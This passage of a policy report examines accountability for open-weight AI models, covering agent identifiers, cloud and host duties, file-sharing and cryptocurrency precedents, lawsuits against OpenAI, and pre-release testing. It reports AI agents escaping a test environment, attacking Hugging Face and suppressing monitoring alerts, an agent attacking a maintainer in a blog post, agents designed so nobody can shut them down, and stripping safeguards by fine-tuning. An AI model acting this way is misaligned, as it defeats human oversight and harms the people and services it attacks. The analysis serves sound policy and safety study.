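3. The bank checks the signature and reads the "agent card", a record of details such as who is responsible for the agent and what it may do. This card allows payments up to $10,000, so the bank pays.
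4. The bank stores the identifier with its record of the payment.

If the agent is running a scam, a regulator can use the identifier to find the card and contact the firm. A dishonest firm may ignore the regulator, but the certifying organisation can cancel the certificate, and every service that checks it will then refuse the agent. The supplier who receives the money may need to know only that an agent sent it.

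An identifier would also have helped Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer whom an AI agent attacked in a blog post. If GitHub had required people to register their agents, he could have reported the agent's identifier, and GitHub could have contacted the operator without naming them to Shambaugh.

The certificate shows who holds the key, but not what the agent will do. The firm could switch to a different model the next day, or a thief could steal the key. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) similarly argues that a service needs evidence of what an agent can do, as well as attestation that it runs on verified hardware.

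### What happens to an agent without one

A bank could reject an unidentified agent, limit it to harmless tasks such as looking up an exchange rate, or ask a person to confirm each payment. But the agent might pose as a human customer on the bank's ordinary website instead of using the interface built for software. Chan and colleagues expect many users to keep to the software interface because it is easier. That is plausible for honest users, but a fraudster has a reason to use the website to avoid the bank's restrictions on agents.

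Services could try to detect these disguised agents, but they would also block people. For example, a hypothetical website gets a million visits a day, 1% of them from disguised agents. Its detector catches 90% of the visits from agents and wrongly flags 2% of the visits from people. It would block 9,000 visits from agents and 19,800 from people, so more than two thirds of the blocked visits would be from people. The results are likely to get worse as agents get better at imitating people.

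For risky actions, a service could instead ask for proof that a particular person is responsible, as banks do when someone opens an account. Chan and colleagues warn that agents might forge identity documents or use stolen ones. They also hope for ways to prove that someone is human without revealing that person's identity. That would protect privacy, but a victim who wanted to sue would still need a name.

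Identifiers would not have stopped the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they broke in rather than asking for permission.

### Voluntary standards and approved agents

If banks, shops and airlines accepted agents only from a few certified companies, people would have to use those companies. Chan and colleagues worry that the companies might log too much, or that their agents might work poorly for some users, such as speakers of less common languages. Many people choose open-weight models to avoid this kind of dependence.

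Chan and colleagues therefore suggest starting with voluntary standards and free software that lets self-hosting users add identifiers to their own agents. They would follow the example of Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues free certificates to websites and helped make encrypted connections normal. They accept that a voluntary scheme would not reveal malicious use, but think it would show where later laws could be useful.

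Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls a web address, not that the applicant is honest or has given a real name. A similar service for agents could let a shop recognise an agent that had cheated it before, but only until the owner got a new certificate. Linking the agent to a person the police could find would require identity checks, which cost money and reduce privacy.

Chan and colleagues would limit the burden by requiring identifiers only where the risk is high, such as on scientific platforms that handle pathogens or dangerous chemicals. They would also prioritize larger businesses over personal use. This seems more sensible than requiring identifiers for every agent, including those doing low-risk tasks such as reading a recipe.

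### The power of a few cloud firms

Oversight by cloud firms poses a greater risk to privacy. A handful of firms dominate the market, so Chan and colleagues say that monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. A firm could infer sensitive information about a customer even without reading prompts, and thieves could steal whatever it recorded. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud firms disclose what data they collect and how often governments ask for it.

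These firms are also concentrated in a few countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites 2024 research that found that only 30 countries had public cloud regions with AI chips, and that the United States and China together had almost half of those regions. A hospital in a country without any would have to accept rules set by foreign companies and governments.

Strict rules could also drive people to providers that don't vet their customers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restrictions work better when people also have an affordable, supervised alternative, such as subsidised access to a monitored cloud service. It reports a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% knew or suspected that their staff were using AI tools their organisations had prohibited. The survey is about workplaces rather than cloud firms, but it suggests that people will work around rules that get in their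 way.

### Are access providers the best-placed parties to act?

Hosts, cloud firms and online services can still refuse access after the developer has lost control of a model, which is the case for relying on them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* quotes Sastry and colleagues (2024), who call computing power a "particularly effective point of intervention" because very few companies make the chips and because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. That means governments can find large data centres, keep people out of them and measure what they use. The law often places a duty on whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, and with a published model that will seldom be the developer.

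This argument is convincing for a model the size of K3, which most people can use only through a host or a cloud firm. Even then, which company is best placed to act depends on the harm. A host can see someone asking for attack code, while a cloud firm sees only that the person has rented a server. A bank may know nothing about the model but can recognise a suspicious transfer and freeze the money. Duties that match what each company can already see would therefore make more sense than general duties on "AI intermediaries".

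The case for relying on hosts, cloud firms and online services is much weaker when a model is small enough to run on an ordinary computer. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that the Qwen3.5 family, released in February 2026, included small models with official instructions for running them. Once someone has downloaded one, they can run it without a host or cloud firm. A fraudster with a small model on a laptop still needs a bank account and a way to contact victims, so banks, email services and websites can still intervene. But someone who makes abusive images on a home computer and keeps them there needs none of these companies.

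## What happened to earlier technologies that had no central operator?

For about 25 years, courts and regulators have dealt with technologies that have no central operator, first in file sharing and then in cryptocurrency. They nearly always found someone to hold responsible, but they were much less successful at stopping the technology.

### Napster, Grokster and BitTorrent

Napster let people copy music from each other's computers. The songs never passed through the company's servers, but it kept a central index of the files that users were offering. In July 2000, a district court ordered Napster to stop helping people copy or distribute the record companies' music, according to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001). The Ninth Circuit modified the order but agreed that the record companies would probably win. Ochoa explains in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows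 Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that Napster could search its index for infringing files and bar the users who shared them. Napster couldn't comply even with the modified order, so an order against one company was enough to shut the service down.

Grokster and StreamCast gave away similar software without a central index. Grokster's program kept the index on some of its users' computers, and StreamCast's program, Morpheus, passed each search from one user to the next. Neither company could see what people copied, and no court could switch off the software that people had already installed. Their case is the closest of the file-sharing cases to a developer publishing a model's weights.

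The lower courts found that the companies were not liable, largely because the software also had lawful uses. In 2005, the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held, in an opinion reproduced by FindLaw, that anyone who distributes a product with the aim of promoting copyright infringement is liable for the infringement that follows. The evidence of that aim was unusually strong. One StreamCast executive wrote that the company was ready to capture Napster's 32 million users if a court shut Napster down. Neither company had tried to filter out copyrighted files, and both earned more from advertising as use of the software grew.

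The Court said that neither failing to filter nor knowing that users infringed would have been enough by itself. It also gave a practical reason for suing distributors, which was that it may be impossible to pursue every infringer when there are so many. People had downloaded well over 100 million copies of the software.

Grokster closed later that year and agreed to pay $50 million. If courts applied the same reasoning to AI, someone who advertised an "uncensored" model as a tool for fraud would face a serious risk of liability. A developer that published a general-purpose model and discouraged misuse would face much less risk under this rule, though a victim could still sue it for negligence.

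Copyright owners had no company like Grokster to sue over BitTorrent. BitTorrent is a protocol, a set of rules that many different programs follow so that people can download pieces of a file from many other users at once. Its inventor, Bram Cohen, did not promote it for piracy. Copyright owners instead pursued the users, the websites that helped people find files, and the companies that connected users to the internet.

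The American music industry began suing users of older file-sharing networks in 2003 and had taken legal action against about 35,000 people when it stopped in 2008. From 2010, film companies and others sued more than 200,000 BitTorrent users in under two years. The plaintiffs knew most of these users only by their network addresses, which BitTorrent shows to everyone sharing the same file.

The first lawsuits seem to have frightened people, at least for a while. In surveys by the Pew Internet Project, the share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% in spring 2003 to 14% at the end of the year, although some people may just have stopped admitting it. The lawsuits didn't end file sharing. Ochoa cites evidence from a later case that peer-to-peer sharing made up 13% of traffic on the network of Cox, an American internet provider, although not all of that was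 illegal.

Website blocking reduced piracy more when courts ordered many sites blocked at once. The economists Danaher, Smith and Telang found that when British internet providers blocked one site, The Pirate Bay, in 2012, its users mostly found other ways to reach pirated files. After the providers blocked 53 sites in November 2014, total piracy among the affected users fell by 22%, and their visits to paid streaming services rose by 6%. This reduction was useful, but most of the piracy continued.

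### What Cox v. Sony says about knowledge

Record companies also sued the internet provider Cox for failing to disconnect customers who infringed copyright. They had sent it more than 163,000 notices in 2013 and 2014. Cox gave customers up to 13 warnings and other sanctions, and in those two years it cut off only 32 for repeated infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

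On 25 March 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for Cox. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a provider is now liable for contributing to a customer's infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way. To prove this intent, a copyright owner must show that the provider encouraged infringement or that its service has no substantial lawful use; showing that the provider knew a particular customer kept infringing is not enough.

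Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that Cox should win, but they would have left room to sue a provider that deliberately aids an infringer. They warned that internet providers now have little reason to act against customers who infringe.

Ochoa criticises the majority for ignoring the difference between a product and a service. A company that sells a video recorder doesn't know which buyers will misuse it and can do nothing about it afterwards. An internet provider has a continuing relationship with its customers and can end it. The developer of an open-weight model is much like the company selling video recorders, while a host is more like an internet provider such as Cox. Under the majority's rule, this difference matters very little, so a host that ignores complaints about a customer's copyright infringement may be almost as safe from liability as a developer that never hears of them.

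The Congressional Research Service expects the decision to make it harder to sue AI companies over what their users do. But unlike an internet provider, a host produces the output on its own machines, so a copyright owner could argue that the host itself infringed. The decision covers only copyright, so it does not settle what a host must do when it learns that a customer is using a model for fraud or hacking. Congress could also change the copyright rule.

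### Tornado Cash and Ooki DAO

Tornado Cash is a "mixer" for cryptocurrency. People deposit money in a common pool and withdraw it later to a different account, so outsiders can't easily connect the two accounts. Smart contracts handle the deposits and withdrawals. These are programs that run on a blockchain, a shared record that thousands of computers maintain. After the developers gave up the power to change the most important contracts, nobody could alter them or switch them off.

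In August 2022, the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had laundered billions of dollars through the service. Six users sued, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The sanctions law allows the government to block property, but according to Greenberg Traurig (2024), the court held that Tornado Cash's unchangeable contracts were not property because nobody could own them or stop others from using them.

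The lower court had taken the opposite view, according to BCLP, treating Tornado Cash as an organisation with an interest in the contracts because they earned it money. The appeals court's decision was fairly narrow. Morgan Lewis (2024) notes that the users sued only over the contracts that nobody could change, while the sanctions also covered some contracts that could be changed, several cryptocurrency accounts and the website's address. The Treasury lifted all sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025.

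The court's reasoning only partly applies to published weights. Nobody can stop other people from using weights that are already public. But a developer usually claims some ownership through a licence, and every running copy is on a machine somebody owns.

Prosecutors had more success against the people behind Tornado Cash. They argued that Roman Storm, one of its founders, helped run and profited from the website most people used to access the contracts. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted him of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business but couldn't agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions. In 2024, a Dutch court had sentenced another developer, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison.

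The founders of Ooki DAO deliberately tried to give up responsibility for their trading platform. They had run it through an ordinary company, but in 2021 they handed control to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group whose members vote on decisions using digital tokens. One founder told members that when regulators asked them to comply, there would be nothing they could do.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a US regulator, sued the DAO anyway. The court treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, a legal category for groups that have never formed a company, and let the CFTC deliver the court papers through the website's help chat and an online forum. Nobody defended the case. In June 2023, according to the CFTC (2023), the court ordered the DAO to pay $643,542 and permanently banned it from trading. The order also covered any company that provided the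 DAO's web hosting or domain name.

The judgment did not make any member personally liable, according to Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*, and it has limited value as a precedent because nobody argued the DAO's side. But the founders and their old company had already paid $250,000 to settle with the CFTC.

| Technology | Whom the authorities reached | What they did not reach |
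|---|---|---|
| Napster | The company | Users, many of whom moved to other networks |
| Grokster and Morpheus | The companies | Copies of the software already on people's computers |
| BitTorrent | Users, websites and internet providers | The protocol |
| Tornado Cash | The developers | The contracts that nobody could change |
| Ooki DAO | The organisation, its founders and its web providers | Ordinary members |

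### AI agents built to run without an owner

Some developers now want to build AI agents that nobody can switch off. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) describes how such agents combine three technologies. The agent controls its own cryptocurrency. It uses this to pay for computing from a network of independent machine owners instead of one cloud firm. It runs in a sealed area of a chip that the machine's owner can't access.

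Open-weight models are important to this plan because an agent with its own copy of the weights doesn't need an account with OpenAI or Anthropic and can move to another machine. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call agents that can pay for and extend their own operation without people a "near-term possibility".

Truth Terminal, the best-known early example, was less independent than it looked. The artist Andy Ayrey launched the chatbot in 2024 with its own account on the social network X. It persuaded the investor Marc Andreessen to give it $50,000 in Bitcoin, and a digital token its fans created was briefly worth about $1 billion. But *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) points out that X could have suspended the chatbot's account at any time. Ayrey also considered setting up a charitable trust whose trustees would hold the chatbot's money and guide its development.

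Hu and Rong describe Spore.fun, where agents issue tokens and create new agents, as close to maximally independent, because even its developers can't shut an agent down. But one of the 13 people Hu, Liu and Rong interviewed said his team had added a "kill-switch" that stops an agent if the market value of its token falls for two weeks. The developers evidently could build in a way to stop agents, though they may not be able to trigger it at will.

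Most of these agents still depend on ordinary companies. Another interviewee said that most would stop working if somebody cut off their data feeds or their access to outside models. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) similarly argues that a cryptocurrency wallet doesn't make an agent independent, since people can still shut down the model or the servers it needs.

If a truly independent agent caused harm, Hu and colleagues ask whether the original developer, the machine owners, the token holders or nobody would be responsible. They give four reasons why existing law might fail:

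- The agent runs in many countries at once, so no single country's law fully applies.
- Its design resists outside control.
- Punishing the person who launched it may not stop it.
- The agent is not a legal person.

Hu and Rong argue that responsibility "systematically evaporates" because each company or person that such an agent relies on has an excuse. Cable companies do not inspect what they carry. The computers that maintain a blockchain process every valid transaction. The machine's owner can't see inside the sealed area, and the chip's manufacturer can't access it remotely.

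This explains well why an agent might be hard to stop, but it is less convincing about liability. Storm and the founders of Ooki could not avoid the law by pointing out that they had given up control. A court could well decide that launching an agent is careless because nobody can stop it. Hu and colleagues interviewed one developer who accepted that his team was legally responsible for its agent because the team controlled whether it kept running.

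The companies that run the underlying infrastructure may also have more power than Hu and Rong suggest. After the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, many of the businesses that assemble transactions for the Ethereum blockchain left out Tornado Cash transactions. Others still included them, so the omissions delayed transactions but did not stop the service.

Hu and colleagues propose building rules into the networks themselves. For example, agents could register an identity and develop a reputation, and the network could deny computing power to those with a bad record. This would work only on networks that adopt the rules, and somebody would have to decide what counts as bad behaviour, which would make them a kind of operator.

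### How far the comparison holds for model weights

A downloaded model, like a copied song, works equally well however few other people have it. BitTorrent, by contrast, is useful only while other people are sharing the file, and Tornado Cash hides money well only if many people use it. If 1,000 people have each deposited the same amount, an investigator who guesses which deposit matches a withdrawal has a 0.1% chance of being right. If honest users leave and only ten deposits remain, the chance is 10%. Sanctions and lawsuits can therefore make a network less useful to criminals just by scaring everyone else away.

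Private use of a model is also much harder to detect. Record companies could collect thousands of BitTorrent users' IP addresses because the protocol made them visible, and anyone can read the transactions on most blockchains. Nothing similar exposes a person who runs a model at home. But the owner of a machine running a copy of a model can normally turn that copy off, while nobody can turn off Tornado Cash's unchangeable contracts.

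The harms from AI can also be much more serious than those from piracy. American law sets damages for copyright infringement at between $750 and $150,000 per work in most cases, and a record company can survive a good deal of copying. Blocking is probably worthwhile if it reduces piracy by 22%, but the same reduction in AI-assisted attacks on hospitals, though welcome, would be far from enough. More serious harm also gives governments a stronger reason to act. Police in many countries would cooperate against someone who attacked hospitals, which they rarely did against someone who shared albums.

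File sharing also declined partly because legal services such as Spotify offered nearly all the same music cheaply and with less trouble. Cheap hosted models may similarly persuade many honest users not to run their own. But no lawful service will offer fraudsters or hackers what they want from an unrestricted model, so hosted models will do little to reduce deliberate misuse.

The biggest difference that makes AI models easier to control than pirated songs is the hardware they need. Any computer could play a pirated song, but most people can use a model the size of Kimi K3 only through a host or a cloud firm. Controlling such a model is therefore closer to controlling Napster than BitTorrent, except that there are many companies to deal with instead of one. Small models that run on a laptop are already much more like songs. As hardware gets cheaper and small models improve, laptops will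 be able to run models with more of the abilities that now need a data centre.

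## How much accountability does a single operator deliver in practice?

Napster could search its index and bar people who shared pirated songs, but it took a court order to make the company do so. A company that runs its own AI model has more power than Napster had, because every request passes through its machines. But someone there still has to notice a problem, decide that it matters and act, sometimes at a cost to the business.

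Two sets of lawsuits against OpenAI in 2026 concern what the company did with this power. They show what can go wrong even when the records exist and the company is easy to find. They are not a fair sample of how such companies behave, since people sue over failures and seldom hear about a ban that worked.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and finally herself, DW reports. Another 27 people were injured, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

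OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described what happened in a letter to Canada's AI minister. In June 2025 an automated system flagged the account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence, its threshold for a referral.

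She then used a second account. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who came back, but it missed her. The company found the account only after her name became public, and then gave the details to the police.

OpenAI had therefore kept a record, noticed the danger and cut off the account, but it had not told anyone who could go and speak to her. O'Leary writes that OpenAI has since loosened its criteria and would refer the same account today. The reason given is that a person planning violence may never tell a chatbot the target, the means and the timing. In the letter, OpenAI also promises direct contacts with the Canadian police and better detection of returning users. The minister wanted more, and asked OpenAI to look again at every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

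In a lawsuit filed in San Francisco in September, British Columbia's government alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders overruled them, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026). "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy," the filing says. No court had tested these claims when Weichel reported on the case. The claim that a call could have prevented the attack is especially hard to prove, since the police would have had to judge the shooter dangerous, and have legal grounds to act, months beforehand.

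False alarms are a real argument for a high threshold. As an invented example, suppose that a chatbot has 500 million users and that 100 of them discuss a genuine plan to kill someone. A very good automated system catches 80 of them and wrongly flags only one in every 100,000 other users, which is still 5,000 people. Fewer than 2% of the flagged users would be dangerous, and sending all the names to the police would expose thousands of novelists, angry teenagers and people in distress to an investigation. But human review is meant to filter out these false alarms. If reviewers did pick out this account and recommend calling the police, false alarms are a poor excuse for not making the call.

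### Ten months to see the conversations

The victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting could easily identify someone to sue. By September, OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, faced 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. Altman had apologised for not alerting the police, but British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". Eby later accused OpenAI of walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

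OpenAI asked the court in California to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. The province replied that OpenAI had decided in the United States not to report the shooter. The province had also asked for her conversations with ChatGPT, and the company had refused to hand them over.

In early December a US judge ordered the conversations released to the public, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The News International adds that most of the redactions must be removed. OpenAI may have had defensible reasons for withholding the conversations, including privacy, but the families needed a lawsuit and almost ten months to obtain a record that one company had held all along.

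### How often do banned users come back?

O'Leary's letter doesn't give the number of banned users who return or the share of them OpenAI catches. The first number is hard for any company to know, because it can count only the returning users it recognises. If a company bans 10,000 people, 3,000 of them open new accounts and it detects 60% of those, it will count 1,800 and report a return rate of 18% when the true rate is 30%. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI learned of its mistake only because the shooter's name was in the news.

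OpenAI and Anthropic also publish reports on accounts they have banned for hacking, fraud and propaganda, and some describe real successes. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic spent about ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banned the accounts as it found them, and warned the victims and the authorities.

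The misuse reports that a company publishes are good evidence that a single operator can catch serious criminals. They are much weaker evidence of how often it does, because the company chooses which cases to include and can't describe the ones it missed.

### California's lawsuit over the July attack

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models in an environment they could escape from, left off the safeguards it puts on public models, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls and constant oversight.

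The state is relying on two laws, one prohibiting unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and the other covering public nuisances, which are interferences with rights that a whole community shares. Neither claim is for ordinary negligence, so the state should avoid some difficulties an injured individual would face, such as tracing a particular loss to a particular mistake. The case is weeks old, and OpenAI has not yet had to answer the allegations in court.

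Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI. According to California's complaint, the company admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had reportedly told the public about only 27 of these incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The state also cites OpenAI's own reports that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and that models get harder to supervise as they become more capable (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

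The state says it has had trouble getting anything more. It served a subpoena on 30 September, and the complaint says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI told reporters that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and cooperated with the Attorney General. It also complained that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

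Some of what OpenAI says is true, and few companies would have let outside investigators in. But the state still doesn't have a full list of incidents.

Accounts differ even on when OpenAI found out. According to the complaint, the company claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In the fuller account that came out over the summer, OpenAI's staff made the connection themselves on 20 July, after an internal alert. Either way, OpenAI had every agent on its own systems but did not understand what they had done until days after the attack ended.

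California is seeking court orders to change how OpenAI works, the return of money and profits, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. The orders to change its practices may matter most. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the penalties would total 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be far larger if the court counted every misled customer.

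The lawsuit is a weaker argument for open weights than it might seem, because the July attack happened during internal testing. A developer that plans to publish its weights also has to train and test the model on its own machines first. Moonshot AI was the single operator of Kimi K3 until it released the model. If K3 had escaped during a test, outsiders would also have depended on Moonshot for the evidence.

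### What outsiders can check when the weights are public

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up control over users, but outsiders can then examine the model without its permission. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) compares this with open-source software, where many people look for flaws and share what they find. With a closed model, the company decides who may test it and how, and often keeps the results private, so everyone else has to rely on the company's own account.

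A job applicant might suspect that an employer's AI model marked her down because of her name. If the model is open-weight, her expert can keep an exact copy, run thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the name, and give the same copy to the employer's expert to check. A digital fingerprint of the files shows that nobody has changed them. If the model is hosted, her expert can often send the same applications through an ordinary account, but only while the company still offers that version. Claude Fable 5, for instance, returned from its June suspension with a classifier that passes some requests to a different model, so a test in July would not have reproduced what a user saw on 9 June.

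Even with the copy of the weights, the applicant would still need the employer to provide its instructions to the model, the model's settings and any further training, because all of these can change the result.

Working without permission matters most in an emergency. Hugging Face turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2 after commercial services refused to analyse the evidence of the July attack. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* points out that the commercial models were able to do the work, but the companies had no way to check that the person sending attack code was the victim. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops technology for sharing data under controls, proposes that victims send proof that the logs came from their own systems, so that the company could make a narrow exception.

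That would be a sensible improvement, although OpenMined is promoting its own approach and doesn't report a trial of it in a real incident. The company could still refuse. A security team in the middle of an attack might reasonably prefer a model it can simply run.

### What the weights don't show

Nobel and colleagues nevertheless doubt that open weights bring the benefits of open-source software. A programmer who finds a bug in open-source code can usually trace it to a line and propose a fix. Someone who finds a flaw in a model's behaviour has only the weights, a compressed and irreversible product of the training data. They compare the model to a cake, which nobody can take apart to learn exactly what went into it.

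One example is a model that uses the word "delve" too often. This might come from a large amount of formal Nigerian English in the training data, but an outsider without the data can only guess. The same problem would arise with a more serious fault, such as giving worse medical advice to women. Outsiders could prove that the bias exists and perhaps reduce it with further training, but they could not establish whether the developer had been careless with its data. A more thorough repair would still depend on the developer. A few developers publish their training data, which solves much of this problem, but most of those with the strongest open-weight models don't.

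Nobel and colleagues also consider misuse a bigger danger than design flaws, and open weights help people who want to misuse models too. When they wrote in 2024, a determined user could remove a model's safeguards for less than $200.

Testing a model's weights also can't show how people have used it, because the weights contain no record of that. Researchers could study Kimi K3 for a year and learn a great deal about how well it writes scam emails, but nothing about how many people have used it to write them. OpenAI could estimate that number for ChatGPT, though it may choose not to. So although public weights make it easier to hold a developer accountable for its model, users are easier to hold accountable when there is a central operator, and a victim of fraud needs that much more.

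### When control itself goes wrong

A company that can switch a model off for everyone can also be made to do so by mistake or for political reasons. The June order against Fable 5 had a doubtful legal basis, and Anthropic's customers had no say in it. OpenMined describes subtler pressure from a pre-release review of the most capable models, set up by an executive order in June 2026. The review was supposed to be voluntary, but within weeks the government had used it to delay releases by OpenAI and Anthropic. According to reports OpenMined cites, this has pushed some developers towards open weights, because nobody can then be pressured into switching the model off.

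Companies can cause similar trouble without government involvement by dropping a model that no longer makes money or changing who may use it. A hospital that has built its software on that model then has to adapt.

However, unlike a release, a shutdown can be reversed, as Fable 5's was in under three weeks. How much this matters depends on how dangerous the model is. Losing a few weeks of work matters little if the model could help someone make a biological weapon, but if it mostly writes code and summarises documents, an unaccountable power to cut everyone off looks like the greater risk.

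The same company also holds the evidence about its own conduct, which is a problem in both sets of lawsuits. The police can't seize a company's data centre as easily as a criminal's computer, and they would need the company's help to understand what they found there.

### Several models, several operators

Even if one company runs every copy of a model, there may be no one in charge of a product that uses it. OpenMined imagines a European recruitment service that runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines to extract details from applications, sends part of the assessment to a model hosted by an American company, and uses a European model to check the ranking. If the service wrongly rejects someone, the American company has a log of only its own step and doesn't know what the other two models did.

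In May the European Commission published draft guidelines that would treat such a combination as a single system when deciding whether it is high-risk, which would give regulators one thing to assess. But OpenMined notes that the guidelines do not yet settle how to divide the blame, or the duty to fix the problem, between the recruitment service and the companies whose models it uses. Closing the weights of all three models would not settle that question either.

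### Comparing models as people actually run them

Comparisons of open and closed models should be based on how companies and users actually behave in each case. Arguments about openness often compare a closed model that has alert staff and complete logs with an open one in the hands of a criminal. Comparing a hospital's carefully supervised copy of an open model with OpenAI's worst month would be just as unfair.

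Suppose that someone discusses a planned attack with a model. The chance that a warning reaches the police is

share of use that a company monitors × chance that it flags the conversation × chance that it refers the case

In the invented example below, a closed service monitors all its users, while only 30% of an open-weight model's use goes through hosts that monitor. In both cases, monitoring flags half of the dangerous conversations it covers.

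| | Company refers 5% of flagged cases | Company refers 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Closed service | 2.5% | 25% |
| Open-weight model | 0.75% | 7.5% |

If the companies behave equally well, the closed service always does better. But an open-weight model with conscientious hosts (7.5%) does better than a closed service that rarely calls the police (2.5%). OpenAI's change of policy after Tumbler Ridge might therefore have done more good than closing another model's weights would.

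Having a single operator is still a considerable advantage, because a company can change its threshold in a week, while nobody can add monitoring to a copy on a stranger's computer. If the Tumbler Ridge shooter had run a model at home, the police might have found the conversations on her computer without waiting for anyone's permission. But no system would have flagged her in June 2025, and her victims' families would have had no decision to challenge in court.

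## What can be required before release?

Before a developer publishes its model's weights, it can test, retrain or delete the model, and a regulator knows whom to contact. Unless the weights are stolen first, the decision to publish them is the last one certain to be made by a single identifiable party. Many proposals for controlling open-weight models therefore focus on that decision.

Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at best make this expensive. Testing the model as released therefore gives little evidence of what a determined criminal will be able to do with it.

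The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* rates the remaining techniques. Its researchers consider the two most important to be removing dangerous material from the training data and audits in which testers have full access to the weights. They call these ratings their best guesses.

### Testing the most dangerous version

Most safety tests send a model prompts and check the answers. Testers who have the weights can also modify the model first, as an attacker would.

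Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous the model could become by training it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). For biology, they trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on exercises in which a player breaks into a test system to find a secret string.

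The modified model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It may have been slightly better at biology than other open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

This is a far better test than asking an unmodified model for something dangerous and recording its refusal. Wallace and colleagues also had more computing power and skill than most criminals. But OpenAI chose the risk level, ran the tests and made the decision, and no law would have required it to stop if the results had been bad.

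Comparing a model only with those already available also lets danger build up over successive releases. If each release is allowed to be 5% more dangerous than the last, five releases can make the best available model 28% more dangerous (1.05⁵ ≈ 1.28), even though each one passed. A fixed limit on ability avoids this, but a developer that stays below it while competitors release models above it loses users without making anyone safer.

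The results can also go out of date, because somebody may later find a better way to train gpt-oss for hacking. A company that runs its own model can repeat the test and add restrictions. OpenAI can repeat the test too, but it can't add restrictions to copies of gpt-oss that people have already downloaded.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model can't easily provide information it wasn't trained on. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on data filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. They then tried to train the missing knowledge into the filtered models, using up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of text on the subject.

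The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with defences added after training, and they were no worse at unrelated tasks. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model, according to Casper and colleagues, but it also removed many harmless documents.

But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt or let the models search for it. Filtering is therefore more effective against someone who has only the model than against someone who already has the right documents and wants help understanding them.

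Other results are weaker. Anthropic reported in 2025 that filtering had cut a model's margin over random guessing by a third on questions about dangerous weapons. The score fell from 33.7% to 30.8% on a test where guessing gets 25%, so the model did little better than guessing even without filtering. Casper and colleagues report that one version of filtering didn't work on gpt-oss. They suspect the details of the method matter a great deal, but developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how.

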